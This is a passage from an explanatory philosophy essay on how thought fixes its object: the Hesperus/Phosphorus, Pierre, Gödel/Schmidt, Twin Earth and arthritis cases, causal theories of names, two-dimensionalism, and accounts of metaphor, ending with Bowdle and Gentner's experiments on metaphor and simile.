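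Those who think there is one object have to explain what the astronomers learned, since Venus had always been identical with itself. They answer that the astronomers came to know a thought that was new to them because its parts have different senses. The astronomers also learned a nontrivial fact about Venus, that it appears both at dusk and at dawn.

Those who think there are two intentional objects can easily explain why it was news that the morning star is the evening star, because nobody can tell just by thinking of Hesperus and Phosphorus that one planet corresponds to both. It is harder for them to say what the news was. Two objects cannot be identical, so "is" in "the morning star is the evening star" would have to mean something like "corresponds to the same planet as". But the astronomers thought they had found out that there had only ever been one star, not that two objects were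 related in a special way. And if each way of thinking of Venus has its own intentional object, two astronomers who argue about how bright the planet is may not be arguing about the same thing.

The one-object view better explains the discovery, but part of the disagreement is about how to count. If a village's postmaster is also its organist, the village has two jobs filled by one person. If "intentional object" names a role, as Crane holds, then Venus fills that role in both of Ava's thoughts, and there is one intentional object. If we follow Anscombe and specify an intentional object by the description under which someone thinks of it, there are two. Saying there are two in this sense is harmless as long as we don't mean that there are two further things besides the planet.

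### Pierre and the two Londons

In the Venus case, each name goes with its own manner of apprehension. Kripke's example of a Frenchman called Pierre shows that names and manners of apprehension do not always pair up this way. The example relies on two principles that people routinely use when they report beliefs. The first is that if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely agrees to a sentence, he believes what it means. The second is that a correct translation of a true sentence is also true.

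Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a city called Londres and comes to think "Londres est jolie". By the two principles, he believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to a shabby part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating anything into French. He says "London is not pretty", so by the first principle he believes that London is not pretty. He still stands by what he said in French, because he doesn't realize that Londres is the city he lives in.

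Kripke considers what we could say about Pierre and finds every option unattractive:

- **He no longer believes that London is pretty.** But he has not changed his mind about anything.
- **He does not believe that London is not pretty.** But his neighbours believe it, and he says the same things as they do for the same reasons. If an electric shock wiped out all his memories of France, he would be just like them, and it is hard to see how losing memories could give him a new belief.
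- **He has neither belief.** This combines both difficulties.
- **He has both beliefs.** Then he contradicts himself. Yet he could be a brilliant logician and still be unable to find the mistake, because what he lacks is information about the city.

Kripke argues that Pierre could associate the same descriptions with both names, though it can seem obvious that he associates different ones. Suppose that Pierre has never been to England and knows London and Londres only as the capital of England, where the Queen lives in Buckingham Palace, and that he learned this once in French and once in English. He may still think that there are two cities, if he also thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries and that "le Palais de Buckingham", which he pronounces in the French way, names a different palace. Simpler cases are common. Many people could say of both Cicero and Tully only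 that he was a famous Roman orator, and could still wonder whether they were two men or one. So if Pierre has two manners of apprehension, they need not differ in the descriptions he would give.

The difference is not simply one of words either. Husserl had used "London" and "Londres" as an example of two words with the same meaning and the same object. Most bilingual speakers use them that way, but Pierre does not. A person can also have two ways of thinking of the same object under a single name. In another of Kripke's examples, Peter learns the name "Paderewski" as that of a famous pianist and later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians have musical talent, so he wrongly concludes that they are two people.

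Some philosophers accept that Pierre has contradictory beliefs. *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* describes this as a popular response and cites Nathan Salmon among its defenders. People who contradict themselves can usually notice it by thinking harder, but Pierre could not. *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* examines David Lewis's reply. Lewis held that both reports about Pierre are true, but that Pierre believes neither the proposition that London is pretty nor the proposition that it is not. This clears Pierre of contradiction, but implies that a true report of a belief need not state what the person believes.

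Kripke offers no solution. He grants that we can describe the situation fully in other terms, for instance by saying that Pierre likes the city he calls "Londres" and dislikes the one he calls "London". But that description doesn't settle whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

Frege took two thoughts to be different if someone could reasonably accept one and reject the other, which is a better way to count ways of thinking than counting words. By this test Pierre has two ways of thinking of London and Peter has two of Paderewski, while someone who knows the facts may have only one of each. But then it is hard to see how a sense can be like the image in the telescope, which is the same for everyone who looks. If the senses of "London" and "Londres" differ for Pierre but not for his bilingual friends, they belong to particular thinkers rather than to the words those thinkers share.

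## Determination: whether the manner of apprehension fixes the object

Frege and Husserl both held the thesis of determination, that thoughts with the same manner of apprehension have the same object. A way of thinking of Venus, for instance, could not also be a way of thinking of Mars. Determination is compatible with having two ways of thinking of one object, as Pierre does with a single city.

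The thesis becomes trivial if the manner of apprehension includes the object. If thinking of the morning star in the usual way partly consists in thinking of Venus, then of course nobody can think of Mars in that way. So a test of determination needs an account of the manner that doesn't mention the object itself. The simplest is that people think of things by describing them to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) associates this view with Frege and Russell, though some scholars deny that Frege held it. It makes three claims:

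1. Someone who thinks of a thing has in mind a description that she believes fits only that thing.
2. Her thought is about whatever the description fits. If it fits nothing, or several things, she is thinking of nothing in particular.
3. Which description she has in mind depends only on what is in her own mind.

The view has some support in ordinary conversation. If a friend says that Boris likes to party, and you know two people called Boris, you can ask which one she means. If she answers "the former prime minister", that seems to settle the question. The view also supports determination, since everyone who thinks of "the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great" is thinking of Aristotle.

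### The man with the martini glass

In a 1966 paper, the philosopher Keith Donnellan argued against the claim that people mean whatever fits their description. In his example, a guest at a party sees a man holding a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but she has still asked about that man, and anyone who knows him can answer. If the description determined whom she asked about, she would have asked about nobody, or about some other man drinking a martini out of her sight.

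Donnellan did not think descriptions always work this way. Suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' society hears that someone at its party is drinking a martini, and asks the same question. He has nobody in particular in mind, and if everyone is drinking water, there is no one he is asking about. In Donnellan's terms, quoted in Cohen's *Donnellan* (2008), the chairman uses the description "attributively", to ask about whoever fits it, and the guest uses it "referentially", to help her listeners pick someone out.

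The case damages the description view less than it seems to. The guest also thinks of the man as the one she is looking at, and this description does fit him, just as "the dark patch" fitted the father whom Anscombe's hunter took for a stag. But unlike "the philosopher who taught Alexander the Great", "the man I am looking at" picks out different men depending on who is thinking it and where. Two guests at two parties could both have it in mind and be thinking of different men. So this defence keeps the claim that the object fits the description but abandons the claim that how the guest thinks of the object determines which object it is, unless her identity and surroundings count as part of how she thinks.

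### Gödel and Schmidt

The guest can see the man she is asking about, but most people have never met the famous people whose names they use. In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given at Princeton in 1970, Kripke uses the example of the logician Kurt Gödel. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, roughly the result that no workable set of axioms proves every truth about whole numbers. Suppose that a man called Schmidt had really found the proof, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. On the description view, these people have been talking about Schmidt whenever they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they are plainly talking about Gödel and have a false belief about him.

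The story is invented, but the same thing happens with real names. The only thing many people believe about Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the axioms for whole numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited him in a footnote. Yet nobody concludes that these people have been using "Peano" to refer to Dedekind.

Kripke's other examples count against the claim that a thinker always has an identifying description. Someone may know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a physicist, which is true of many people, and still be able to talk about him. Someone else may say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but be able to explain the theory only as Einstein's.

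One reply is that by "Gödel" people mean the man to whom most people attribute the proof. Kripke has two objections. First, suppose most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms, but one student still credits Peano. The reply implies that she means Dedekind when she says "Peano", but she means Peano and has a false belief about him. Second, the reply is circular. People can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they can already refer to him, so the attribution can't explain how they refer to him.

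Kripke accepts that descriptions fix what some names refer to. The London police, for example, used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. Kripke also considers someone who reads the proof and says that Gödel used a certain kind of argument at one step. She might seem to be talking about the proof's real author, whoever that is. He answers that she would withdraw the remark if she learned that Schmidt had written the proof, so she was still using "Gödel" to refer to Gödel. He is probably right about the name, but her thought may well have been about whoever wrote the proof.

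### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) made a similar case about words for substances and species. He argued that two assumptions cannot both be true: that knowing what a word means is just a matter of being in a certain state of mind, and that a word's meaning determines which things it applies to.

Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its rivers and lakes. People there call it "water", and it looks and behaves like water, but it is a different chemical, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, and his double lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings, the same beliefs about what they call "water" and the same words running through their heads. Yet Oscar's word applies to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, so their states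 of mind do not determine what their words apply to.

Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar could not have an exact double on a planet without any. Putnam's other examples avoid this difficulty. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart. Someone who buys a gold ring relies on experts in the same way. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and compares such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which takes one.

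Putnam argues that even in 1750 "water" did not apply to both liquids. A visitor from Earth would have called XYZ "water" without hesitation, but on his view the visitor would have been wrong, because by "water" people mean whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in their own lakes. Finding out which liquids are the same may take a lot of research. This is convincing for water but not for every word. The stones that people call jade turned out to be two different minerals, and both still count as jade. So whether hidden structure matters seems to depend partly on whether speakers think of something as a single kind of stuff or as anything that looks and feels a certain way.

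Twin Earth does not show which of the two assumptions is false. Oscar and his double can both think "I have a headache" in the same way, though each is thinking about himself. If "water" works like "I", they also think of their liquids in the same way, and determination is false. Putnam prefers to say that "water" means different things on the two planets, so meaning determines what a word applies to but is not in the head. His reason is that if people on Twin Earth changed their word to "quaxel", we would not want to say that "quaxel" meant the same as our "water".

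Putnam's choice is a form of externalism, the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. Internalists hold that content depends only on what is in the mind or head. In *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, Jacquette (2017) considers the difference between trying to refer to something and succeeding. An internalist could use this difference to argue that meaning belongs to the attempt, which is the same for Oscar and his double, and that only their success depends on where they live.

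### Arthritis in the thigh

The American philosopher Tyler Burge applied externalism to beliefs as well as words. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) attacks the claim that a person's way of thinking depends only on what is in his own mind. He describes a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, such as that his wrists hurt more than his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised but accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

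Burge then imagines that the patient had lived the same life up to this visit, with the same aches and the same words heard and spoken, but in a community that uses "arthritis" more broadly. Doctors and dictionaries there apply it to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. When this patient says he has arthritis in his thigh, he is right.

Burge concludes that in the imagined community the patient has no beliefs about arthritis. The word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, he has no other word for it, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. His beliefs are about a wider class of ailments, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* calls "tharthritis". Yet his body, his experiences and the words in his head are the same in both cases.

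If Burge is right, the example is compatible with determination. The patient thinks of his ailment in one way in the actual community and in another way in the imagined one, so the example does not show one manner of apprehension with two objects. It would instead refute the claim that the manner is settled inside the thinker's head.

Internalists can reply that the patient was only mistaken about a word. In both communities he believed that his thigh had the disease doctors call "arthritis". That belief is false where doctors use the word narrowly and true where they use it widely. This is a fair account of what he told his doctor, and it explains why he accepted her correction. It is less plausible for his other beliefs. When he wakes up and thinks that his arthritis is worse today, he seems to be thinking about his joints, not about how doctors use a word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology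 of 'Arthritis'*, argues that both internalists and externalists have claimed far more for Burge's argument than it shows.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

On Kripke's account, a chain of speakers, rather than a description, connects "Gödel" to Gödel. The chain starts with a "baptism", in which parents name their baby. Their friends learn the name from them and pass it on, eventually to people who have never met the person and may know almost nothing about him. Each learner must intend to use the name for the same thing as the speaker he learned it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark lacks that intention, so he starts a new chain.

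The actual chain determines whom the speaker is talking about, even if he is wrong about where he got the name. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from people who were talking about the Roman orator, but thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it only for a German spy. He is still talking about the orator. Kripke offered this as a better picture than the description view, not as a complete theory, and he recognized that some chains don't preserve reference. "Santa Claus" may lead back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him.

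In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a name can come to refer to something else without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard about it. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a simplified version of what followed. Polo described Madagascar as an island, and European mapmakers drew one. In about 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, blown off course, found a large island where his map showed Madagascar and gave it that name. Everyone in the chain meant to use the name as others did, so Kripke's picture seems to imply that a tourist who books a flight to Madagascar today is talking about the mainland.

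Defenders of the causal account disagree over which link in the chain counts. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, stresses that a name is typically tied to its bearer many times, as people keep perceiving the thing after its baptism. On his view, the name gradually moved to the island as more people used it while looking at the island. Michaelson objects that this view needs a way to weigh new uses against old ones, and that Dias's crew would have gone on talking about the mainland for months after they landed. He suggests instead that Dias baptized the island by accident. Whether Dias did so depends on what happened later, just as Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" count as the first scat singing partly because of the music that followed. Michaelson picks Dias rather than Polo as the baptizer because Polo had never seen the island and had no other way of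 thinking about it.

Michaelson's suggestion works better for words than for thoughts. Later events can plausibly decide whether a remark started a custom, but it would be strange if what Dias had in mind on deck depended on what mapmakers did after his death. He was looking at the island, and that seems enough for him to have been thinking about it, whatever his word referred to.

Names without bearers are another difficulty. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by a supposed planet he called Vulcan. The causal chain behind "Vulcan" ends at this proposal, without reaching a planet. Sainsbury describes a logic in which every simple sentence containing a name without a bearer is false.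 This makes "Vulcan is hot" false, but does not explain how a thought of Vulcan differs from a thought of Zeus. A causal theorist can at least point to the names' different histories.

How people think of a thing also matters at the start of a chain. When a woman points at a dog and says "This is Randy", she is also pointing at the front of a dog and at a member of a species. The name seems to belong to the dog because she is thinking of a particular animal. Philosophers call this the "qua-problem", from the Latin for "as". Yang (2017) argues in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* that it is also a problem for Evans's own theory, on which a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it.

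### Knowing which thing is meant

Defenders of descriptions can include the chain in the description. By "Gödel" a speaker might mean the man her teacher called by that name. Kripke answers that people often forget or misremember where they learned a name. John Searle's proposal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, avoids relying on memory by saying that to think of water is to think of whatever is causing one's current experiences of an apparently clear, drinkable liquid. This gives the right answer on both Earth and Twin Earth, but few people who want a glass of water are thinking about what causes their experiences. And because the description mentions the thinker's own experiences, Oscar and his double can share it and still think of different liquids.

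In a book published in 1982, after his death, Evans argued that nobody can think about a thing without knowing which thing it is, so a causal chain is not enough for thought. People can know this by perceiving the thing, being able to recognize it, or knowing something true of it alone. Suppose a woman met two identical twins on different days and has forgotten one of the meetings. Her memory comes from one twin, but she couldn't tell him from his brother or say anything true only of him. By Evans's standard, she can't think about that twin in particular.

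The standard seems reasonable for her but too strict for people who are just learning a name. Someone who overhears the name "Feynman" can ask "Who is Feynman?", and they seem to be asking about Feynman because they don't know which man he is. A follower of Evans can say that this person is using the name to ask about him but does not yet have a thought about him. This reply is consistent, but it implies that people can ask questions they are unable to think.

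Evans and John McDowell also defended what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "object-dependent" senses, which nobody could grasp if the object did not exist. These senses make determination true, but only by including the object in the manner of apprehension. They also imply that someone who hallucinates a man across the room only seems to herself to have a thought about him.

The French philosopher François Recanati treats ways of thinking of an object as mental files. When the guest sees the man with the glass, she opens a file on him and records in it that he is drinking a martini. The file is about him because he is the source of its information, even if the information is wrong. The view also accounts well for Pierre, who can have two files on London even if both contain the same descriptions.

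Research on perception gives the idea some support. Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, discuss experiments in which people kept track of several moving objects among others that looked exactly the same. They must have done this by following the objects' positions and movements. This suggests that people can single out a thing without first describing it, though following a moving shape is very different from thinking about Gödel. Even so, files do not save determination, because Oscar's file on water and his double's could match word for word.

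In *Fixing Reference*, the philosopher Imogen Dickie (2015) argues that a group of beliefs is about the thing on which the thinker's ways of justifying them converge. She bases this on the principles that a belief is about the thing whose properties make it true or false, and that someone whose beliefs are justified will be unlucky if they are not true. In *The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, she compares this to a telescope focused on something in the night sky, which gives a wrong picture only if something interferes, such as a dusty mirror.

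Dickie's account seems to handle the Gödel case well. Suppose a student looks up where Gödel was born and reads that it was in Brno. This is normally a reliable way to get Gödel's birthplace right, but only luck would make it right about Schmidt. The student's beliefs are therefore about Gödel, and it is bad luck that a fraud has made one of them false. But Dickie's explanation may be circular. Looking at a man is a good way to justify beliefs about him, but we seem to need to know already whom these particular beliefs are about before we can say that looking at him justifies them.

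### One manner in two environments

The two-dimensional view, which David Chalmers, Frank Jackson and David Lewis have defended, gives the thinker's mind and surroundings separate parts in settling the object. If *s* is the manner of apprehension and *e* is the environment, the object *o* depends on both:

*o* = *f*(*s*, *e*)

We can compare our world with one in which dust hides Venus before dawn, so the bright body people see then is Mars. In that world, XYZ flows in the rivers.

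| Manner of apprehension (*s*) | Object in our world | Object in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| The bright body seen before dawn | Venus | Mars |
| The bright body seen after sunset | Venus | Venus |
| The clear, drinkable liquid around here | H₂O | XYZ |

A thought of the bright body seen before dawn is about Venus in our world, but would be about Mars in a world where Mars was that body. Determination is therefore false if it means that the manner of apprehension fixes the object whatever the environment. The example does not refute the weaker thesis that, within one environment, the same manner always leads to the same object. The environment must include the thinker's location, because Earth and Twin Earth could be in the same universe, and "around here" would pick out a different liquid on each.

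The table also helps explain why it was news that the morning star is the evening star. The two ways of thinking pick out the same planet in our world but not in the second. Until astronomers made their observations, they could not tell which kind of world they lived in.

The view is called two-dimensional because it considers a possible world both as the one the thinker lives in, as in the table, and as one she only imagines. In our world "Phosphorus" refers to Venus, and it still does when someone says that Phosphorus might never have been visible before dawn. An ordinary description such as "the body seen before dawn" doesn't work this way, because nothing can fit it in an imagined world without being seen before dawn there. Some philosophers therefore describe Phosphorus as "the body actually seen before dawn", which still refers to Venus when we imagine Venus out of sight.

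The formula depends on a good account of *s*. For someone who knows nothing about Feynman except his name, *s* would have to be something like "the man from whom my use of this name comes", which few people have consciously in mind. And if Burge is right, the arthritis patient's way of thinking depends on his community, so we cannot change the environment and keep *s* the same. A two-dimensional theorist can reply that *s* includes only what the patient would share with his counterpart in the imagined community, perhaps "the disease that people around here call 'arthritis'". This makes the formula work, but it repeats the internalist's account of the patient and has the same weakness.

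The formula separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that the manner of apprehension fixes how a person means a thing, which is true almost by definition. The other is that it fixes which thing she means, which is false if the same manner can lead to different things in different environments. The claims are easy to confuse because we can answer a question about what someone is thinking of by saying how she means it or which thing it is. If we ask what the guest at the party had in mind, one answer is "a man drinking a martini", which gives her intentional object as Anscombe would specify it. Another is the name of a man who was drinking water, which gives the real object.

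The manner of apprehension still helps fix which thing a person means, because it determines what her environment must contain for the thought to have an object, whether a body in the sky, a kind of liquid or the person a name goes back to. Le Verrier thought of Neptune and Vulcan in much the same way, each as the planet disturbing another planet's orbit, but only Neptune existed.

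## Literal and figurative thought

When Romeo sees Juliet at her window and says "Juliet is the sun", his thought is about Juliet, and he is thinking of her as the sun. Juliet is the target of the metaphor, and the sun is its source.

Romeo's claim is only about Juliet, though he also has the sun in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* describes a "double aboutness" here, since talk of the sun seems to become talk about Juliet while remaining about the sun. But if Juliet turns out to be dull and cruel, Romeo is wrong, whereas a mistake about the sun might not matter. People who call a man a gorilla usually mean that he is violent, which can be true even though real gorillas are shy. Swapping the terms also changes what the claim is about. "Money is blood" is about money, which keeps an economy alive by circulating, while "Blood is money" is about blood and suggests that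 people can gain by shedding it.

### Metaphors and mistakes

Someone who sees Venus before dawn and mistakes it for a star is also thinking of one thing as another. His thought is about Venus, just as the party guest's question was about the man whose martini glass held water. But he believes that Venus is a star, so an astronomer can correct him by telling him it is a planet. Telling Romeo that Juliet is a girl would not correct him, because he already knows it.

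Some metaphors are literally true, such as "No man is an island", so a metaphor cannot be defined as a falsehood that the speaker does not believe. Camp (2008), in *Showing, Telling and Seeing*, suggests a better criterion. Suppose a guest at a cocktail party says "George W. Bush is a primate" to suggest that Bush is a thoughtless, aggressive dope. The guest is using a metaphor, although all humans are primates. Now suppose a primatologist says it at the start of a long analysis of Bush's foreign policy in terms of dominance and territory. Camp thinks the primatologist's remark would eventually stop sounding like a metaphor, because the primatologist is thinking of Bush as something he actually is. On this view, people think figuratively about a thing when they use something else to think about it. The stargazer who thinks of Venus as a star is not doing this, because he believes Venus is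 a star.

People can slip from figurative to literal thought without noticing. René Descartes wrote that he would describe the visible world "as if it were merely a machine". The philosopher Colin Turbayne argued that Descartes and other mechanists lost track of the "as if" and came to believe that the world was a machine. They were thinking about the world throughout, but their way of thinking about it changed from a pretence to a theory.

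### How the sun changes thoughts of Juliet

Yavuz (2019), in *Etkileşimci Metafor Kuramının Eleştirisi*, a critique in Turkish, sets out Camp's account of how metaphors work. The account starts from what Camp calls a characterization, which is roughly a person's stereotype of a thing. A characterization can include features that the person finds fitting but knows the thing lacks. For example, someone can characterize gorillas as violent while knowing that they are not.

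The features in a characterization are not just a list. Some are more prominent, which means that they come to mind more easily. Most people who know of Immanuel Kant think of his books before they think of the town where he lived. Some are also more central, which means that they explain others. Romeo thinks that Juliet makes other women look dull because she is a model of beauty and goodness, so her beauty and goodness are more central to his characterization of her. A listener who hears "Juliet is the sun" then goes through these steps, usually without being aware of them:

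1. He calls up his characterizations of Juliet and the sun.
2. He looks for features of Juliet that match the most prominent and central features of the sun. The match may be exact, or it may be an analogy. The sun is the brightest thing in the sky, and Juliet is the most beautiful woman in Verona.
3. The matching features become more prominent and central in how he thinks of Juliet. The sun also burns people, but nothing about Juliet matches this, so he ignores it.
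4. He may add a feature to his characterization of the target if it is prominent in the source, fits what he already knows and suits the conversation. Someone who hears that Bill is a bulldozer may learn that Bill lets nothing stand in his way.
5. He takes the speaker to be claiming that the target has the features he has picked out.

The listener thinks about Juliet throughout, but the way the listener thinks of her changes. The change can be subtler than the difference between the morning star and the evening star. Camp gives the biblical example of King David, who slept with Bathsheba and had her husband Uriah sent to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells David about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb and served it to a visitor. David is furious with the rich man, and Nathan says, "Thou art the man." David already knew what he had done, and he knew that taking what belongs to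 others is wrong. The story changes which of these facts stand out to him and how he connects them.

David presumably concludes for the first time that he has acted wickedly, but he could have concluded this from what he already knew. Frege and Husserl distinguished ways of thinking about an object by what a person could accept or say about it. Their tests work well for separating two thoughts of Venus, but they may not detect a change of emphasis like David's.

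The story also changes what David is thinking about. Nathan tells it because of David, but David at first thinks about a rich man who does not exist. David turns his attention to himself only when Nathan says, "Thou art the man."

### Interaction or a filter

Camp's account develops one that the philosopher Max Black proposed in 1954. His example was "Man is a wolf". Listeners bring to mind what Black called the "associated commonplaces" about wolves, such as that they are fierce and hunt in packs, and these commonplaces organize how the listeners think of people. Black described this as an interaction between two thoughts that gives the word "wolf" a new meaning for the occasion.

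On Searle's view, the words in a metaphor keep their ordinary meaning, but the speaker means something different by them. The listener notices that the sentence would be absurd if meant literally, then uses various principles to work out what the speaker might mean instead. He may consider what is true of the source by definition, what people merely believe about it, or what it brings to mind. Finally, he rules out any meaning that could not be true of the target. Searle could see no real resemblance between a cold object and a cold person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he gave up hope of completing his list of principles.

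Yavuz prefers an account like Searle's, in which the target acts as a filter. The listener takes the features he associates with the sun and asks which of them could apply to Juliet. This produces much the same interpretation as Camp's matching, using a method people also need for literal speech. They have to judge a flat table and a flat country, for example, by different standards.

The filter also handles some negative sentences better. Suppose two people agree that Juliet is plain, and one of them says "Juliet is not the sun". On Camp's account, the listener first matches features of Juliet with features of the sun and then applies the "not". But since he thinks Juliet is plain, he may find no suitable features to match. Camp could reply that the listener considers which features he would add to his characterization of Juliet if she were the sun, and takes the speaker to be denying that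 she has them. This is plausible, but it makes Camp's account much more like Yavuz's.

The filter is a simpler explanation of what a speaker is claiming, but it does less to explain what happened to David. He needed to see his actions differently more than he needed to learn which features of the rich man applied to him.

### Whether metaphors say anything

Reimer (2008) explains in *Metaphorical Meanings* that the American philosopher Donald Davidson thought the words of a metaphor mean only what they literally mean, and that the speaker has no further message for listeners to grasp. On this view, "Juliet is the sun" is just false, but hearing it can make people notice things about Juliet.

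Davidson has two good arguments that a metaphor doesn't give a word a new meaning. One is that nobody can finish listing what a rich metaphor brings to mind, any more than they can list all the facts a photograph conveys. The other involves a visitor from Saturn, whom you teach the word "floor" by pointing at floors and stamping on them. The visitor then takes you to Saturn, where you look back at the earth and say "floor", remembering that Dante had called the earth a small round floor. If a metaphor were a new meaning for a word, it would hardly matter whether the visitor took this as poetry or as another vocabulary lesson. But it matters a great deal, because the metaphor, unlike a vocabulary lesson, is about the earth rather than a word.

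Camp agrees that a way of thinking about something is not itself a claim, but she argues that people also use metaphors to make claims. Nathan could have told his story and then remarked how sad it was that Uriah, who loved his only wife, had died. That would have hinted at a connection he could later deny having meant. Instead he says "Thou art the man", which accuses the king and puts Nathan in danger. People can also ask questions and give advice in metaphors. If a friend tells a lonely man to be a spider and cast out his thread, the man can follow the advice.

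Reimer combines the two views. On her account, a speaker who says that tree trunks are straws for thirsty leaves and branches means that water reaches the leaves through the trunk. The speaker also wants listeners to see trunks as straws, which no literal sentence can make them do. This is a reasonable compromise. Davidson is right that a paraphrase omits something, but this does not show that the speaker claimed nothing.

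### Seeing one thing as another

Davidson, Camp and Reimer compare metaphor to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. When someone switches from one to the other, the lines stay the same, but the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears.

Stock (2013), in *Some Reflections on Seeing-as, Metaphor-Grasping and Imagining*, doubts that the comparison explains much. She goes through the supposed similarities and finds that each is too common to show a special connection:

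- Both seem to involve applying a new concept to something. But people apply concepts whenever they recognize anything, including a real duck on a pond.
- Both last for a definite time, and both happen to a person rather than being something she directly does. But the same is true of experiences in general, such as pains.
- In both, something can suddenly dawn on a person. But someone who has been staring absently at a flower can also suddenly notice its colour.

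Stock adds that someone who understands Romeo's metaphor has both Juliet and the sun in mind, whereas someone who sees the drawing as a duck need only be directly aware of the duck. She concludes only that defenders of the comparison have not justified it, not that it is wrong.

One reply is that seeing-as can be part of metaphor without being unique to it. Camp herself thinks that literal details can change a whole way of thinking, as when someone hears one revealing fact about a neighbour and never thinks of him in the same way again. For her, the most important similarity is that the same parts take on a new organization, and Stock's examples do little to undermine this. Noticing a flower's colour adds a fact about the flower, but it doesn't usually change the significance of everything else about it.

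Reimer also gives an example in which seeing-as differs from belief and no picture is involved. A student who finds Davidson's theory crazy hears an expert call it plausible. She trusts the expert and so believes it is plausible, but for the moment she still sees it as crazy. There seems, then, to be a way of thinking of something that differs from having beliefs about it. "Seeing-as" is a convenient name for it, but Stock is right that naming it does not explain how it works.

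### From comparison to category

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson claim that most ordinary thought is metaphorical. People say that a relationship has hit a dead end, that a couple is at a crossroads or that a marriage is on the rocks. Lakoff traces all these phrases to a habit of thinking of love as a journey. The lovers correspond to travellers, the relationship to their vehicle, and their difficulties to obstacles on the way.

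If Lakoff and Johnson are right, figurative thinking is much more common than it seems. People who use these phrases would still be thinking about love, though they would be thinking of it as a journey. The evidence is also open to doubt, because many phrases began as metaphors, and people who use them may no longer think of the source. "Blockbuster", for example, was once the name of a bomb that could destroy a city block, and most people who call a film a blockbuster do not know this.

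Experiments by the psychologists Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), bear on this doubt. Bowdle and Gentner argue that people understand a new metaphor by comparing two things. Someone who hears that Socrates was a midwife matches Socrates with the midwife, his students with the mothers and their ideas with the babies. A baby develops inside its mother before the midwife arrives, so the listener can infer that the ideas were already developing in the students. If speakers keep using a word as a metaphor in the same way, it comes to name a general category. "Blueprint", for example, means an architect's plan but now also covers anything that provides a plan. People can then understand "A gene is a blueprint" by putting genes in this category, without comparing them to architects' drawings.

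The researchers tested this using the difference in form between metaphors and similes. "A gene is a blueprint" has the same form as "A sparrow is a bird", which puts something in a category, while "A gene is like a blueprint" has the form of a comparison. If the theory is right, similes should suit new figures of speech better, and metaphors should become more suitable as the figures become conventional.

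In one experiment, 16 students at Northwestern University read 32 figurative statements, each written as both a metaphor and a simile, and rated which form was more natural. In another, 32 students read the statements in one form or the other and pressed a key as soon as they understood each one.

| Kind of statement | Preference for metaphor over simile (1 to 10) | Time to understand as a metaphor | Time to understand as a simile |
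|---|---|---|---|
| New, such as "A mind is (like) a kitchen" | 2.81 | 3.2 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Conventional, such as "Faith is (like) an anchor" | 4.35 | 2.1 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

People understood new figures faster as similes and conventional ones faster as metaphors, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the advantage of conventional metaphors was weaker, because the effect held across the students but not reliably across the statements. Bowdle and Gentner also predicted that students would describe both things, as in "Both obsessions and tumours grow inside you", more often when explaining conventional similes than when explaining conventional metaphors, but the students did so about equally often, in 26 and 22 percent of cases.

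Readers also found the conventional statements more apt, which might have explained the results. But among the new statements, the advantage for similes was not smaller when the figure was more apt, and students preferred the simile form more strongly.

The third experiment tested whether practice could make new figures of speech more conventional within a single session. Forty-eight students read pairs of similes, such as "An acrobat is like a butterfly" and "A figure skater is like a butterfly", and completed a third one of their own. Twenty minutes later, they rated whether "A ballerina is a butterfly" or "A ballerina is like a butterfly" was more natural. The average preference for metaphors was 3.87 out of 10 after this practice and 3.52 for sources they had not seen before. Practice with literal comparisons, such as "A moth is like a butterfly", made little difference (3.62). The effect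 of the similes was small but surprising, since reading similes increased the preference for metaphors.

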